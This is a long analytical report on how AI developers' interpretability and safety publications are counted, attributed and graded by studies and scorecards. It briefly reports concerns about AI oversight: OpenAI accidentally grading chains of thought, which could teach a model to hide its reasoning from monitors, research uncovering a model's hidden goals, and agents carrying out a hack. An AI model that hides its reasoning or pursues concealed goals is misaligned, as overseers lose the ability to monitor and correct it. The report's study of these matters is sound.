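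The search returned 9,439 papers, and they picked out the research on "safety and reliability" in two stages. First, a program kept every paper whose title or abstract contained one of 23 terms, among them "safety", "interpretability", "bias", "testing" and "trust". This roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then checked whether each remaining paper was relevant and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. The high rejection rate is unsurprising, since words like "control" and "evaluation" appear in all sorts of technical papers. The first stage can also lose relevant work, because a paper whose abstract describes "circuits" and "features" but uses none of the 23 terms may never reach the language model.

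The language model also put each paper into one of eight categories, again from its title and abstract:

- **Testing and evaluation:** measuring what models can do, how they behave and where they fail.
- **Alignment:** making models behave as people intend before release, including work on deception.
- **Post-deployment risks and model traits:** the effects of products in use, such as addictiveness, persuasion and flattery.
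- **Ethics and bias:** finding and reducing unfair treatment of particular groups.
- **Multi-agent and agentic safety:** risks from systems that act on their own or interact with each other.
- **Interpretability and transparency:** explaining how models behave and reach decisions.
- **Policy and governance:** laws, standards and company oversight.
- **Privacy and security:** protecting systems and data from attack or misuse.

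Strauss and colleagues name three OpenAI models in different parts of their paper (o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini), which makes their classification hard to repeat exactly.

Companies account for 383 of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers, and universities for 795. Many papers have authors from several organisations, so for most of their analysis Strauss and colleagues use fractional authorship, which divides credit for a paper according to each organisation's share of its authors. A company with three of a paper's twelve authors is credited with a quarter of the paper. Counted this way, the companies' total falls to 255.

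Google DeepMind has an adjusted total of 969 generative AI papers across all subjects, compared with 369 for Microsoft, 64 each for OpenAI and Meta, and 62 for Anthropic. Safety and reliability research makes up 16% of the companies' adjusted output and 12% of the universities'.

The row labelled "All Generative AI" in one of their tables must leave out safety papers, because its 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers add up to 8,261, and the total reaches 9,439 only after adding the 1,178 safety papers. Dividing the companies' 383 safety papers by 2,157 therefore overstates their safety share, at 18%. The correct figure, before any adjustment for authorship, is 383 out of 2,540, or 15%.

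Strauss and colleagues give company figures for interpretability only in charts. Their chart of paper numbers has no label where an organisation has fewer than ten adjusted papers in a category. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore have nine interpretability papers, about a seventh of everything it published in those five years, without the chart showing the number. They write that companies concentrate on alignment and testing. The five companies' 255 papers cover all eight categories, so their interpretability papers can be only a fraction of that total.

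### The companies' place in the field

A 2026 project gives a better idea of how common interpretability research is outside the companies. It classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine-learning conferences. The project used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 subjects.

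The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, about 28% of the safety papers and just over 1% of all the papers the conferences accepted. Methods for training models to be aligned were second, with 457. Until 2023, more papers were about resisting hostile inputs than about interpretability.

The figure of 657 includes only interpretability papers that the model also classified as safety research. Explainable AI belongs to a different class, so the conferences must have accepted other papers about understanding models that it leaves out.

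About three quarters of the safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, so the 28% mainly describes the field after the period that Delaney and colleagues studied. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 figure is already 999, and it doesn't include NeurIPS.

The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to particular organisations. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, though each company led fewer papers than that. Some papers may be counted for more than one company, so together the three contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers.

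These company figures cover every safety subject. Applying the field's 28% to Anthropic's 51 papers would suggest about 14 on interpretability, but Anthropic's record suggests that its share differs from the field's. The project's data are public, so someone could replace this guess with a count by matching the organisations to the subjects.

Some smaller collections give more detail about the field but don't divide it by company. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a 2025 review of safety research, sorts papers by research programme. It lists 44 on sparse coding (a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders), 12 on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and only three on "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to practical safety problems. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's new priorities suggests that the company has since moved somewhat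 towards the pragmatic approach.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a newcomer to the field built by following citations. The search started from about 350 known papers and gathered about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read about 3,000 that it confidently identified as safety research. This method favours work that other researchers cite in the usual way. The first version included nothing from Distill, the journal that published OpenAI's Circuits thread.

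The broadest estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research across many areas of technology. The field has no accepted definition of AI safety research, so ETO wrote its own very broad one and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

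The current version of the almanac, ETO's online database, covers 2019 to 2024. It includes 11,829 safety articles with American authors, which ETO puts at 21% of the world total. That implies a total of about 56,000. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models over the same six years.

ETO has no separate figure for interpretability, although ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists explainable machine learning among the notable clusters in earlier data. ETO's figures are also a poor guide to frontier developers. Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles omits OpenAI and Anthropic but includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, with 93.

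### Which figures can be compared

| Count | Period | Research covered | Safety papers | Interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Safety papers from three companies | 80 | 19 (24% of safety papers) |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | 1,178 | Shown by company only in charts |
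| Conference classification | 2019 to 2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 55,794 accepted papers | 2,328 | 657 (28% of safety papers) |
| ETO | 2019 to 2024 | English-language AI research worldwide | About 56,000 | No separate figure |

The 24% and the 28% are the most reasonable pair to compare, because both are shares of safety papers and both come from classifications that give each paper only one subject. At 28%, the companies would have published 22 or 23 interpretability papers out of 80 instead of 19. That difference is too small to mean much, given the different years and definitions. The figures are not evidence that the three companies, taken together, neglected interpretability compared with other safety research. But Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 papers, so the combined share doesn't describe Google DeepMind or OpenAI well.

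Strauss and colleagues' figures of 16% for companies and 12% for universities are also reasonably comparable, because they used the same filter for both. The companies' 16% is not comparable with the conferences' 4.2% or ETO's 2%, so it doesn't show that companies care more about safety than everybody else. The 16% is a share of generative AI papers, the 4.2% is a share of all accepted conference papers, and the 2% is a share of all AI research. The definition of safety also differs between the three counts.

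The companies' rankings also depend on which papers are counted. Of the three developers, Anthropic has the most interpretability papers in the data from Delaney and colleagues but the fewest safety papers at the conferences. These results are compatible because the conference figures cover all safety subjects and leave out anything a company published only on its website. Agreement between Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues about Anthropic or OpenAI would not be independent confirmation, because Strauss and colleagues reused the earlier study's list of those companies' papers.

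All these company figures are also out of date for interpretability. The period Strauss and colleagues studied ended four days after Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers came out, and Gemma Scope 2, OpenAI's weight-sparse models and everything Anthropic published in 2026 came later. The conference data extend into 2026, but the project's published totals don't separate each company's interpretability papers from its other safety research.

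## How far do the counts depend on the method?

Changing one rule can double or halve a company's total. Google DeepMind has either 42 or 107 safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences, depending on how much credit it gets for papers that other organisations led. Comparisons of interpretability research are especially sensitive to such changes, because the companies have so few papers in the main count that adding three makes a visible difference.

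### Papers that the search missed

In October 2024, a month after Delaney and colleagues corrected their count, Zach Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024) brought the study to the attention of readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind commented that the dataset missed about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability output for the period. Oscar Delaney asked him which papers were missing, and Conmy named seven items:

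- three papers on mechanistic interpretability;
- two research posts, which he considered comparable to the *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic that the dataset did include;
- two more papers that qualify under a wider definition of the subject.

Conmy justified the wider definition by pointing to human feedback, the study's largest category. He thought Delaney and colleagues had put almost any paper in that category if it dealt with the later stages of training and mentioned "aligning" something.

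Delaney acknowledged this limitation of his method. His two searches had missed most of the papers because their titles lacked the keywords and Google DeepMind's website did not link to them. He declined to add them because adding papers for only one company would be ad hoc and make the comparison inconsistent. As for the posts, he had included *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's website listed it as a paper, and he preferred to let each company decide what it called a paper.

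Delaney was right not to adjust just one company's total. But the same search method can find a larger share of one company's work than of another's. The preprint search relied on words in titles, and Delaney and colleagues give "Melting Pot 2.0", a Google DeepMind paper on how AI systems interact, as an example of a paper it could not find. Letting companies decide what counts as a paper also favours whichever company has the loosest definition.

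The table shows how much the missing items affect Anthropic's share. The first column of percentages uses the figures in the study's text, 12 papers out of 17. The other two use the corrected total of 19, of which Anthropic probably wrote 12 to 14.

| Google DeepMind items added | 12 of 17 | 12 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 63% | 74% |
| The three missing papers | 60% | 55% | 64% |
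| All seven items | 50% | 46% | 54% |

Conmy's remark also allows a rough estimate for Google DeepMind alone. If the three missing papers were about half of its total, the dataset already had about three. Anthropic's lead would then shrink from 12 against 3 to 12 against 6, or to 12 against 10 if all seven items are counted. The last comparison is unfair to Anthropic because Conmy applied the wider definition only to his own company's work. He also wasn't looking for missing Anthropic or OpenAI papers, so even the middle row of the table corrects only Google DeepMind's total.

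### Credit for shared papers

Many papers have authors from several organisations, and there are three common ways to share out the credit. Primary attribution gives the whole paper to the organisation that led it. Any-author counting gives a full paper to every organisation with at least one author. Fractional authorship, which Strauss and colleagues use, divides the paper:

credit for a company = number of authors from that company ÷ total number of authors

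The company's total is the sum of these fractions over all papers. Suppose that two companies, A and B, and a university publish three papers between them:

- Paper 1 has five authors, all from company A.
- Paper 2 has ten authors. The university led it and supplied seven of them, company A supplied one and company B two.
- Paper 3 has four authors. Company B led it and supplied three of them, and company A supplied one.

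| Rule | Company A | Company B | University | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any-author | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Fractional authorship | 1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.35 | 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95 | 0.7 | 3 |

The two companies are level under primary attribution, but A is ahead under the other two rules. Any-author counting also gives six credits for three papers, so adding up different organisations' totals would count some papers more than once.

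The review by Sharkey and colleagues is a real example of the same effect. Apollo Research, a non-profit, led it, but three authors list Anthropic as their affiliation and two list Google DeepMind. Each company therefore gets no paper under primary attribution and one under any-author counting. Because the review has more than twenty authors, fractional authorship gives Anthropic less than 0.15 of a paper and Google DeepMind less than 0.1. A footnote marks work done before joining Anthropic, so a counter also has to choose between an author's employer during the research and their employer at publication.

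Google DeepMind had at least one staff member as an author on 107 conference papers. It led 42 of these and contributed to 65 led by others. By number of papers led, the company comes third, behind MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. But the project applied a looser test to organisations that aren't companies. It could credit a fellowship programme with leading a paper that mentioned the programme only in the acknowledgements, while a company had to have its own authors in the lead.

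Fractional authorship can also change the balance between companies and universities. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, it reduces the companies' count of safety and reliability papers by a third, from 383 to 255, and the universities' count by 45%, from 795 to 438, so the companies' share of the combined total rises from 33% to 37%. Strauss and colleagues also assign each author to one institution and give preference to the 11 they track, so someone who works for both Google DeepMind and an untracked university counts entirely for Google DeepMind.

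Primary attribution and fractional authorship are better than any-author counting for studying what a company chose to publish, because any-author counting gives a company full credit when one employee helps on a university project. Any-author counting is more useful for measuring how much of the field's research a company's staff contribute to.

### Where the counters look

Because OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, Strauss and colleagues added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Meta, so research posts by those companies were counted only if they were in OpenAlex. They acknowledge that the gap for Meta probably makes corporate research look less influential than it is.

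A conference count has the opposite bias. It leaves out posts, preprints, workshop papers and anything never submitted, including much of what Anthropic publishes. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists papers and blog posts together, and Anthropic comes first with 21 outputs, ahead of Google DeepMind with 14 and OpenAI with 13. In the any-author conference count, the order is Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic. The comparison is loose, because Arb Research presents only a selection of each company's work and covers a shorter period. Arb Research also warns that its review mostly captures work on problems that researchers can already write a paper about.

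Informal work, such as forum and blog posts, takes more effort to add to a database than papers do. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a collection whose creator was still looking for a good way to include such posts after publishing the first version.

Tools are even easier to miss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's December 2025 release as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. A count of papers would include that release as one item if a paper accompanies it and omit it otherwise.

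### Sorting papers by title and abstract

After collecting the papers, the people counting them have to decide which are about interpretability. Reading thousands of papers in full is impractical, so most go by the title and abstract. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to classify each publication from its title alone.

Interpretability researchers often choose titles that mean little to outsiders. Strauss and colleagues list all 23 terms in their first-stage keyword filter, so readers can check whether it would catch such papers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which gives each article a title and a short description, lists six substantial research articles from January 2022 to March 2024. Only *Toy Models of Superposition* has one of the 23 terms in its title or description. The title and description of the 2023 study of a one-layer transformer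 include "interpretable" but not "interpretability", so an exact search for the listed terms would reject it. Some of these articles may have passed the real filter, which used abstracts where they were available, because abstracts are usually longer than these descriptions. But 92 papers in the final dataset had no abstract.

Broader search terms would find such papers but also bring in irrelevant ones. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, dropped some search terms for interpretability because they were too broad.

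Language models are more flexible than keywords, but they also make errors. Conmy found that GPT-4o had mislabelled two papers as mechanistic interpretability. Delaney replied that his team had already moved both in its final version, one to safety by design and the other to human feedback. The two errors would have inflated a category of 19 papers by about a tenth if nobody had checked them.

ETO was more careful in developing its broad definition of safety research. Staff at CSET labelled articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. ETO then built a classifier to imitate their decisions, using separate sets of articles to develop, train and validate it. Testing a classifier on articles left out of its training makes it possible to estimate its error rate, which a spot check by the people who wrote the prompt cannot do reliably.

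### Short notes and major papers

Even a perfect search and a perfect classifier leave the question of what to count as one item. Anthropic's list has 15 entries between January 2022 and March 2024:

- five are *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic describes as collections of small updates;
- four are informal notes or reflections, such as "Interpretability Dreams";
- six are the substantial research articles.

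Anthropic's output for those 27 months is therefore 6, 10 or 15 items, depending on whether the count includes the notes and the updates. It would be higher if each small update counted separately. A simple count gives one of the *Circuits Updates* the same weight as *Toy Models of Superposition*. Stein-Perlman calls paper counting crude for this reason, but he also considers it the best method available, perhaps supplemented by some impressions from friends.

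Citations can be used to give important papers more weight, but a few papers can dominate the total. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations, but say in a footnote that their data seem to omit the citations of a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including them would raise the company's total by 73%, to about 30,700, and its average per paper from about 280 to about 480. That paper isn't about interpretability, but one paper could easily change the total as much in a category with only a handful of papers. Citation counts also undervalue recent work, because citations take years to build up, and they favour the forms of publication that other researchers habitually cite.

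The number of authors is no better as a measure of effort. Fractional authorship gives every author equal weight, so someone who spent a year on the experiments earns the company as much credit as someone who commented on a draft. It also ignores team size, so a company that supplies all the authors gets credit for one paper whether there are two or 20. Multiplying by team size would fix that but would reward companies for adding names.

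A third possibility is to have an AI model judge each paper. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* uses Claude to score papers on novelty, applicability and other criteria, but advises readers not to rely much on the results. For now, a plain count that shows major papers and short notes separately is easier to defend than any of these weightings.

### Papers written with AI

Counting papers makes some sense as long as each one takes people a lot of work, but AI is weakening that assumption. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with much more safety research over time, and cited OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain neurons as an early example. They thought AI companies were especially well placed to benefit because their internal models are often better than those available to the public. Anthropic has since had AI agents use interpretability tools to look for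 a hidden flaw in a model.

If AI reduces the work of writing a paper, a company could double its output without assigning another researcher to interpretability. A rising count would then be weak evidence that the company was giving the subject higher priority. A company with a better internal AI model might also overtake its rivals' paper counts without committing more to interpretability.

AI help can be valuable, but somebody has to check the results. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents carried out a hack in 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence to examine that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". An interpretability team that generates thousands of feature descriptions or candidate circuits could run into the same problem and publish results faster than it can verify them.

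AI-written papers will probably distort counts of preprints and web posts more than conference counts, since the three conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions. Conference counts could still be distorted, because reviewers can be overwhelmed. None of the counts described here measures how much of a paper AI wrote, so they can't show how large the effect already is.

### What a count should disclose

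Readers can allow for most of these choices if they know what the counter did. At a minimum, a count should come with:

- the sources, search terms and dates for each company, including any place searched for one company but not for another;
- a public list of every item, so that people who know the work can spot omissions;
- the number of items found, removed at each stage and kept;
- the rule for short updates, posts, duplicate versions and tools;
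- each company's total under at least two attribution rules;
- the exact model and prompt used for classification, with an error rate from papers that people labelled by hand;
- an estimate of how much of each company's output the search found;
- a dated record of corrections.

Delaney and colleagues do well on several of these. They published their list of papers and their code, and the study's web page has a dated notice of the correction. One LessWrong reader still found it hard to follow how they chose the final set of papers, and asked for a flow diagram like those in ROSES, a reporting standard for evidence reviews.

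The estimate of coverage is the hardest item to supply because it needs a second list that doesn't come from the same search. Whoever does the count could ask one interpretability researcher at each company for a list of the team's work and check how much of it the search had found. Conmy's comment amounts to an informal version of this check for Google DeepMind, by which the search found about half of the team's work. Without the same check for Anthropic and OpenAI, there is no sound way to adjust the three totals for what the search missed.

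## How do safety scorecards treat this research, and what do the other developers publish?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard, grades nine AI companies on safety and counts their published safety research, but it has no separate grade or count for interpretability. Its totals since 2023 are 46 works for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, nine for Meta and four for Alibaba. The institute found no work that met its definition from Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, though these companies may still have studied their models' internals.

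### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). The staff grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

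Seven outside experts then graded the companies. A reviewer gives each company one letter for a whole domain, not one for each indicator, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

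overall score = average of the six domain scores

Very little of the overall score can depend on interpretability. If all seven reviewers grade a company's existential safety and one gives it a C instead of a D because of its interpretability research, the domain score rises by a seventh of a point and the overall score by about 0.02. If all seven did the same, the overall score would rise by 0.17, less than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (2.66 to 2.28). The overall score also reflects watermarking, whistleblowing policies and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

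### What the research indicator counts

The Index covers research mainly through its "Technical AI Safety Research" indicator, one of four in the existential safety domain. This domain concerns extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other three indicators cover a company's strategy for those risks, its monitoring of AI used inside the company, and its support for outside researchers.

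The research indicator lists works that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It includes mechanistic interpretability, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, tests for dangerous capabilities, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Tools, code and data also count, although they nearly always come with a paper.

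The list excludes research that focuses on capabilities, papers on hallucinations, and model cards (also called system cards), so it can miss work that is clearly interpretability research. For example, it might exclude a study that traces why a model invents facts, because the study concerns hallucinations, and it doesn't count findings that appear only in a system card.

Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which ran to July 2025, for AI Lab Watch, his project on companies' safety practices, although he considers paper counting crude. The institute's staff extended the list to 31 May 2026 and added companies he hadn't covered.

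The reviewers get a table with the number of works for each company and year, and a link to the full list. A reviewer who doesn't follow the link can't tell a company with ten interpretability papers from one with ten tests of dangerous capabilities. Sorting the linked list by subject would give the missing interpretability count.

### How the count changed from 2025 to 2026

Both 2025 editions had the same indicator. The table shows their totals beside the 2026 totals, along with the latest domain grades. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

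| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 34 | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 28 | 30 | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 12 | 19 | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 9 | F |
| Alibaba | – | 2 | 4 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0 | F |

The Future of Life Institute also revised its figures for earlier years, so the growth in these totals is not a publication rate. Anthropic's total rose by 14 between the two summer editions, after the institute added 19 works from 2025 and 2026 and cut its 2023 figure from 12 to 7. OpenAI's total rose by 16, but five of those are extra works from 2024, a year the institute had already counted in the Summer 2025 edition.

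In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the yearly figures seem to have stayed in the previous edition's column order when the companies' names moved. As printed, xAI has 12 works over three years but a total of zero. The yearly figures are unusable, though the totals look fine.

The instructions to reviewers changed as well. In Summer 2025, the scale for existential safety was based only on how likely a company's strategy was to prevent a catastrophe. Since Winter 2025, the scale has mentioned research plans in its description of an A and a "research focus" in its description of a C. This gives reviewers more reason to reward a company for doing research, even if its overall plan is unconvincing.

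### What the existential safety grades reflect

Publishing more research doesn't reliably bring a better grade. Google DeepMind has 12 more works than OpenAI in the 2026 edition but a lower grade. Meta, with nine works, and Mistral, with none, both get an F.

Research may explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three. They scored above the other companies only because of their stronger research records and support for outside researchers.

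Those research records cover every safety subject, so Anthropic's D+ is not a grade for its interpretability research alone. Reviewers may also disagree about the value of interpretability research, and at least one doubts that it should be a company's main technical safety strategy. A reviewer with that view could give a low grade to a company that publishes a lot of it.

Interpretability also appears in the evidence on strategy, where the three companies look quite different. Anthropic's entry includes a 2023 statement of six research priorities, among them mechanistic interpretability. It also includes Amodei's aim of having tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems".

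Google DeepMind's entry describes two essays from December 2025 in which its interpretability team explained why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now relies more on practical stand-in tasks to measure progress. It counts uncovering a model's secret goals among the field's successes, even though the researchers who did this understood the model very incompletely.

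OpenAI's entry has more on written reasoning than on models' internals. Its system cards now include tests of how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the chains had become harder to monitor.

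### Meta, Alibaba and the companies with no entries

Five of **Meta**'s nine works in the Index are from 2024, one is from 2025 and three are from 2026. Even if all nine were about interpretability, that would be fewer than the 12 to 14 papers Anthropic appears to have published in a shorter period, based on Delaney and colleagues' data. Meta may have published more than nine interpretability papers, though. Strauss and colleagues credit the company with 64 generative AI papers up to March 2025, and the Index would omit any interpretability paper among them that nobody judged relevant to extreme risks.

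Meta has also promised to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release. The Future of Life Institute says these reports will cover risk assessments, test results, safeguards and the reasons for deploying the model. They could include interpretability evidence, but the count excludes model cards, so it would probably exclude this evidence too.

**Alibaba.** The list includes one Alibaba work from 2024, two from 2025 and one from 2026, so at most four can be about interpretability. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, which a company can measure without looking inside a model.

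The zero is more informative for xAI than for the other companies, because the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. But xAI's total would be above zero if the count credited companies with their advisers' papers. In Summer 2025, the institute noted that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, publishes research, but not formally for xAI.

**Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu AI, is the clearest case of safety work that a paper count can miss. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute credits it with "some proactive safety research built into products". In its survey answers, the company describes a safety centre that works on classifiers and jailbreak prevention, and an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. In May 2024, one of its executives told an industry conference that the company had started a "Superalignment" initiative to make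 superhuman AI follow human values. None of these descriptions mentions interpretability, so they are evidence only of unpublished safety work in general.

The institute found no qualifying research by DeepSeek, but the company releases its models' weights and some intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints are valuable for interpretability because a researcher who finds a circuit in the finished model can look for it in earlier copies and work out roughly when it formed.

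**Mistral** joined the Index only in 2026 and did not answer the survey, so its zero is based on a single search. It too releases the weights of several models.

#### Why a zero is weak evidence

For Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute describes its search only as "additional research by the FLI team". It lists no search terms, databases or languages alongside the count. Delaney and colleagues explained their search in much more detail but, by Conmy's estimate, still missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output.

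Chinese-language interpretability studies from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai could be missing from both the institute's count and ETO's figures. ETO covers only research in English. The institute's staff do use Chinese sources, and their evidence for Z.ai's "Superalignment" initiative was a report in a Chinese business newspaper, but the description of their count doesn't mention a search for technical papers or research posts in Chinese.

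In its 2026 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute identified no deep access to xAI's models for outside researchers. Its winter edition, seven months earlier, had listed the weights of Grok-1, an older xAI model, as publicly available. The institute may have left Grok-1 out because it is no longer close to the frontier, but someone who read only the 2026 edition could wrongly conclude that xAI had never released any weights.

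A fairer search would start from each company's research pages, in both English and Chinese, and then look for preprints and conference papers by its staff. It would also include interpretability papers with no obvious link to extreme risks. Until somebody does this, the safest reading of the Index is that these six companies publish much less safety research in prominent places than the leading three.

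A developer can also contribute to interpretability research without publishing any, by releasing model weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all do this, so outsiders can train sparse autoencoders on their models or trace circuits in them. The Index counts released weights separately, as support for outside researchers, so its research totals don't include this contribution.

### Missing data on explainability

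No other scorecard supplies the missing interpretability figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, concludes that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on explainability, fairness or privacy over time.

Stanford HAI uses "explainability" broadly, to mean a quality of the finished system that doesn't depend on anyone studying its internals. One example in its report is a fraud detector that shows investigators which features of a payment triggered the alert and gives the merchant a reason for it.

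The missing data therefore concern results rather than publications. Tracking explainability would require running the same test on successive models, such as whether users can predict what a system will do after reading its explanations. A complete list of every company's papers wouldn't provide those results. Progress on such a test also wouldn't show how much research a company had published, because the company could improve its explanations with methods it kept secret or took from others.

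Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, such as the coding test SWE-bench, but few publish scores on tests of responsible AI, a broad category in which it includes explainability.

### The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure how much AI companies disclose. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

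The main gaps that Stanford HAI identifies concern training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. These gaps are not evidence that companies are publishing less interpretability research, because a company could publish a detailed circuit diagram of its latest model without disclosing any of this information. Stanford HAI treats transparency and explainability as separate dimensions of responsible AI.

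Its summary of the fall doesn't mention an interpretability score. Even if one of the index's questions covers interpretability, an average over many questions can't show how companies answered that one, and the average can also change because the questions or the companies have changed. To learn anything about interpretability from the index, a reader would need the same companies' scores on a relevant question from at least two years.

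### Disclosure rules

Laws could make companies disclose more. The Future of Life Institute summarises rules from the European Union and several American states in its 2026 evidence. As summarised, the rules cover how companies assess and manage risk, and none clearly requires a company to publish interpretability research.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report to the European Commission's AI Office on each model's safety and security. In the report, the company describes the model and its behaviour, explains why it considers proceeding acceptable, and documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks. Signatories must also keep records of their models' architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and show them to the AI Office on request.

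Interpretability could enter these documents indirectly. If a company decides a model is safe to release partly because probes found no sign of deception in its activations, that finding would probably belong in the report as part of the company's justification. The case for including it would be weaker if the company didn't rely on it. But the report goes to a regulator, and outsiders who count publications might never see it.

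According to the institute's summary, the public disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish and explain any important change within 30 days. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions. A safety framework sets out a company's procedures for handling serious risks, so a company could comply fully without an interpretability team.

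All three laws also require a transparency report, which is a more likely place for interpretability evidence. The exact wording of each law, including any exceptions for trade secrets and security, determines what the report must contain. A paraphrase is not enough to tell whether a company that used interpretability in its risk assessment would have to describe the method or could report only the conclusion. A duty to report evidence about one model is also narrower than a duty to publish research, since it would not cover work on toy networks or general methods.

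As the Future of Life Institute describes them, two voluntary pledges that other developers have signed don't ask companies to explain how their models work inside. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a Chinese industry framework that asks companies to disclose their safety governance and give clear information about what their models can and can't do. Mistral has signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which ask companies to be open about how they carry out their safety promises but allow them to withhold sensitive commercial information.

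## How does the pace of research compare with the pace of product releases?

By most ways of counting, Anthropic published more interpretability research per new model in 2025 than in 2024 or in the first seven months of 2026. This comparison has to rely on Anthropic's own lists, because nobody seems to have regularly published figures on interpretability papers per product release for any developer. Two other partial measures of pace are the share of a company's published research that concerns safety and the delay between a model's release and the publication of research on its internals.

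### The safety share of published research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke estimated how much of three companies' published research was safety research and how that share changed over time. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. That is about six items a year for OpenAI, 17 for Anthropic and 78 for Google DeepMind.

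Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, so a title with a 51% chance of being about safety counted the same as one with a 99% chance.

The last step was to fit a regression for each company, which estimates the probability that a publication is classed as "safety" at each date and assumes that this probability changes gradually over the years. The estimates form a line of straight segments joined end to end, so the trend can change direction.

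Anthropic's line shows what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. He concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging it and OpenAI by their latest output might rank them equal. But the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data are better evidence of a change within Anthropic than of any ranking of the companies.

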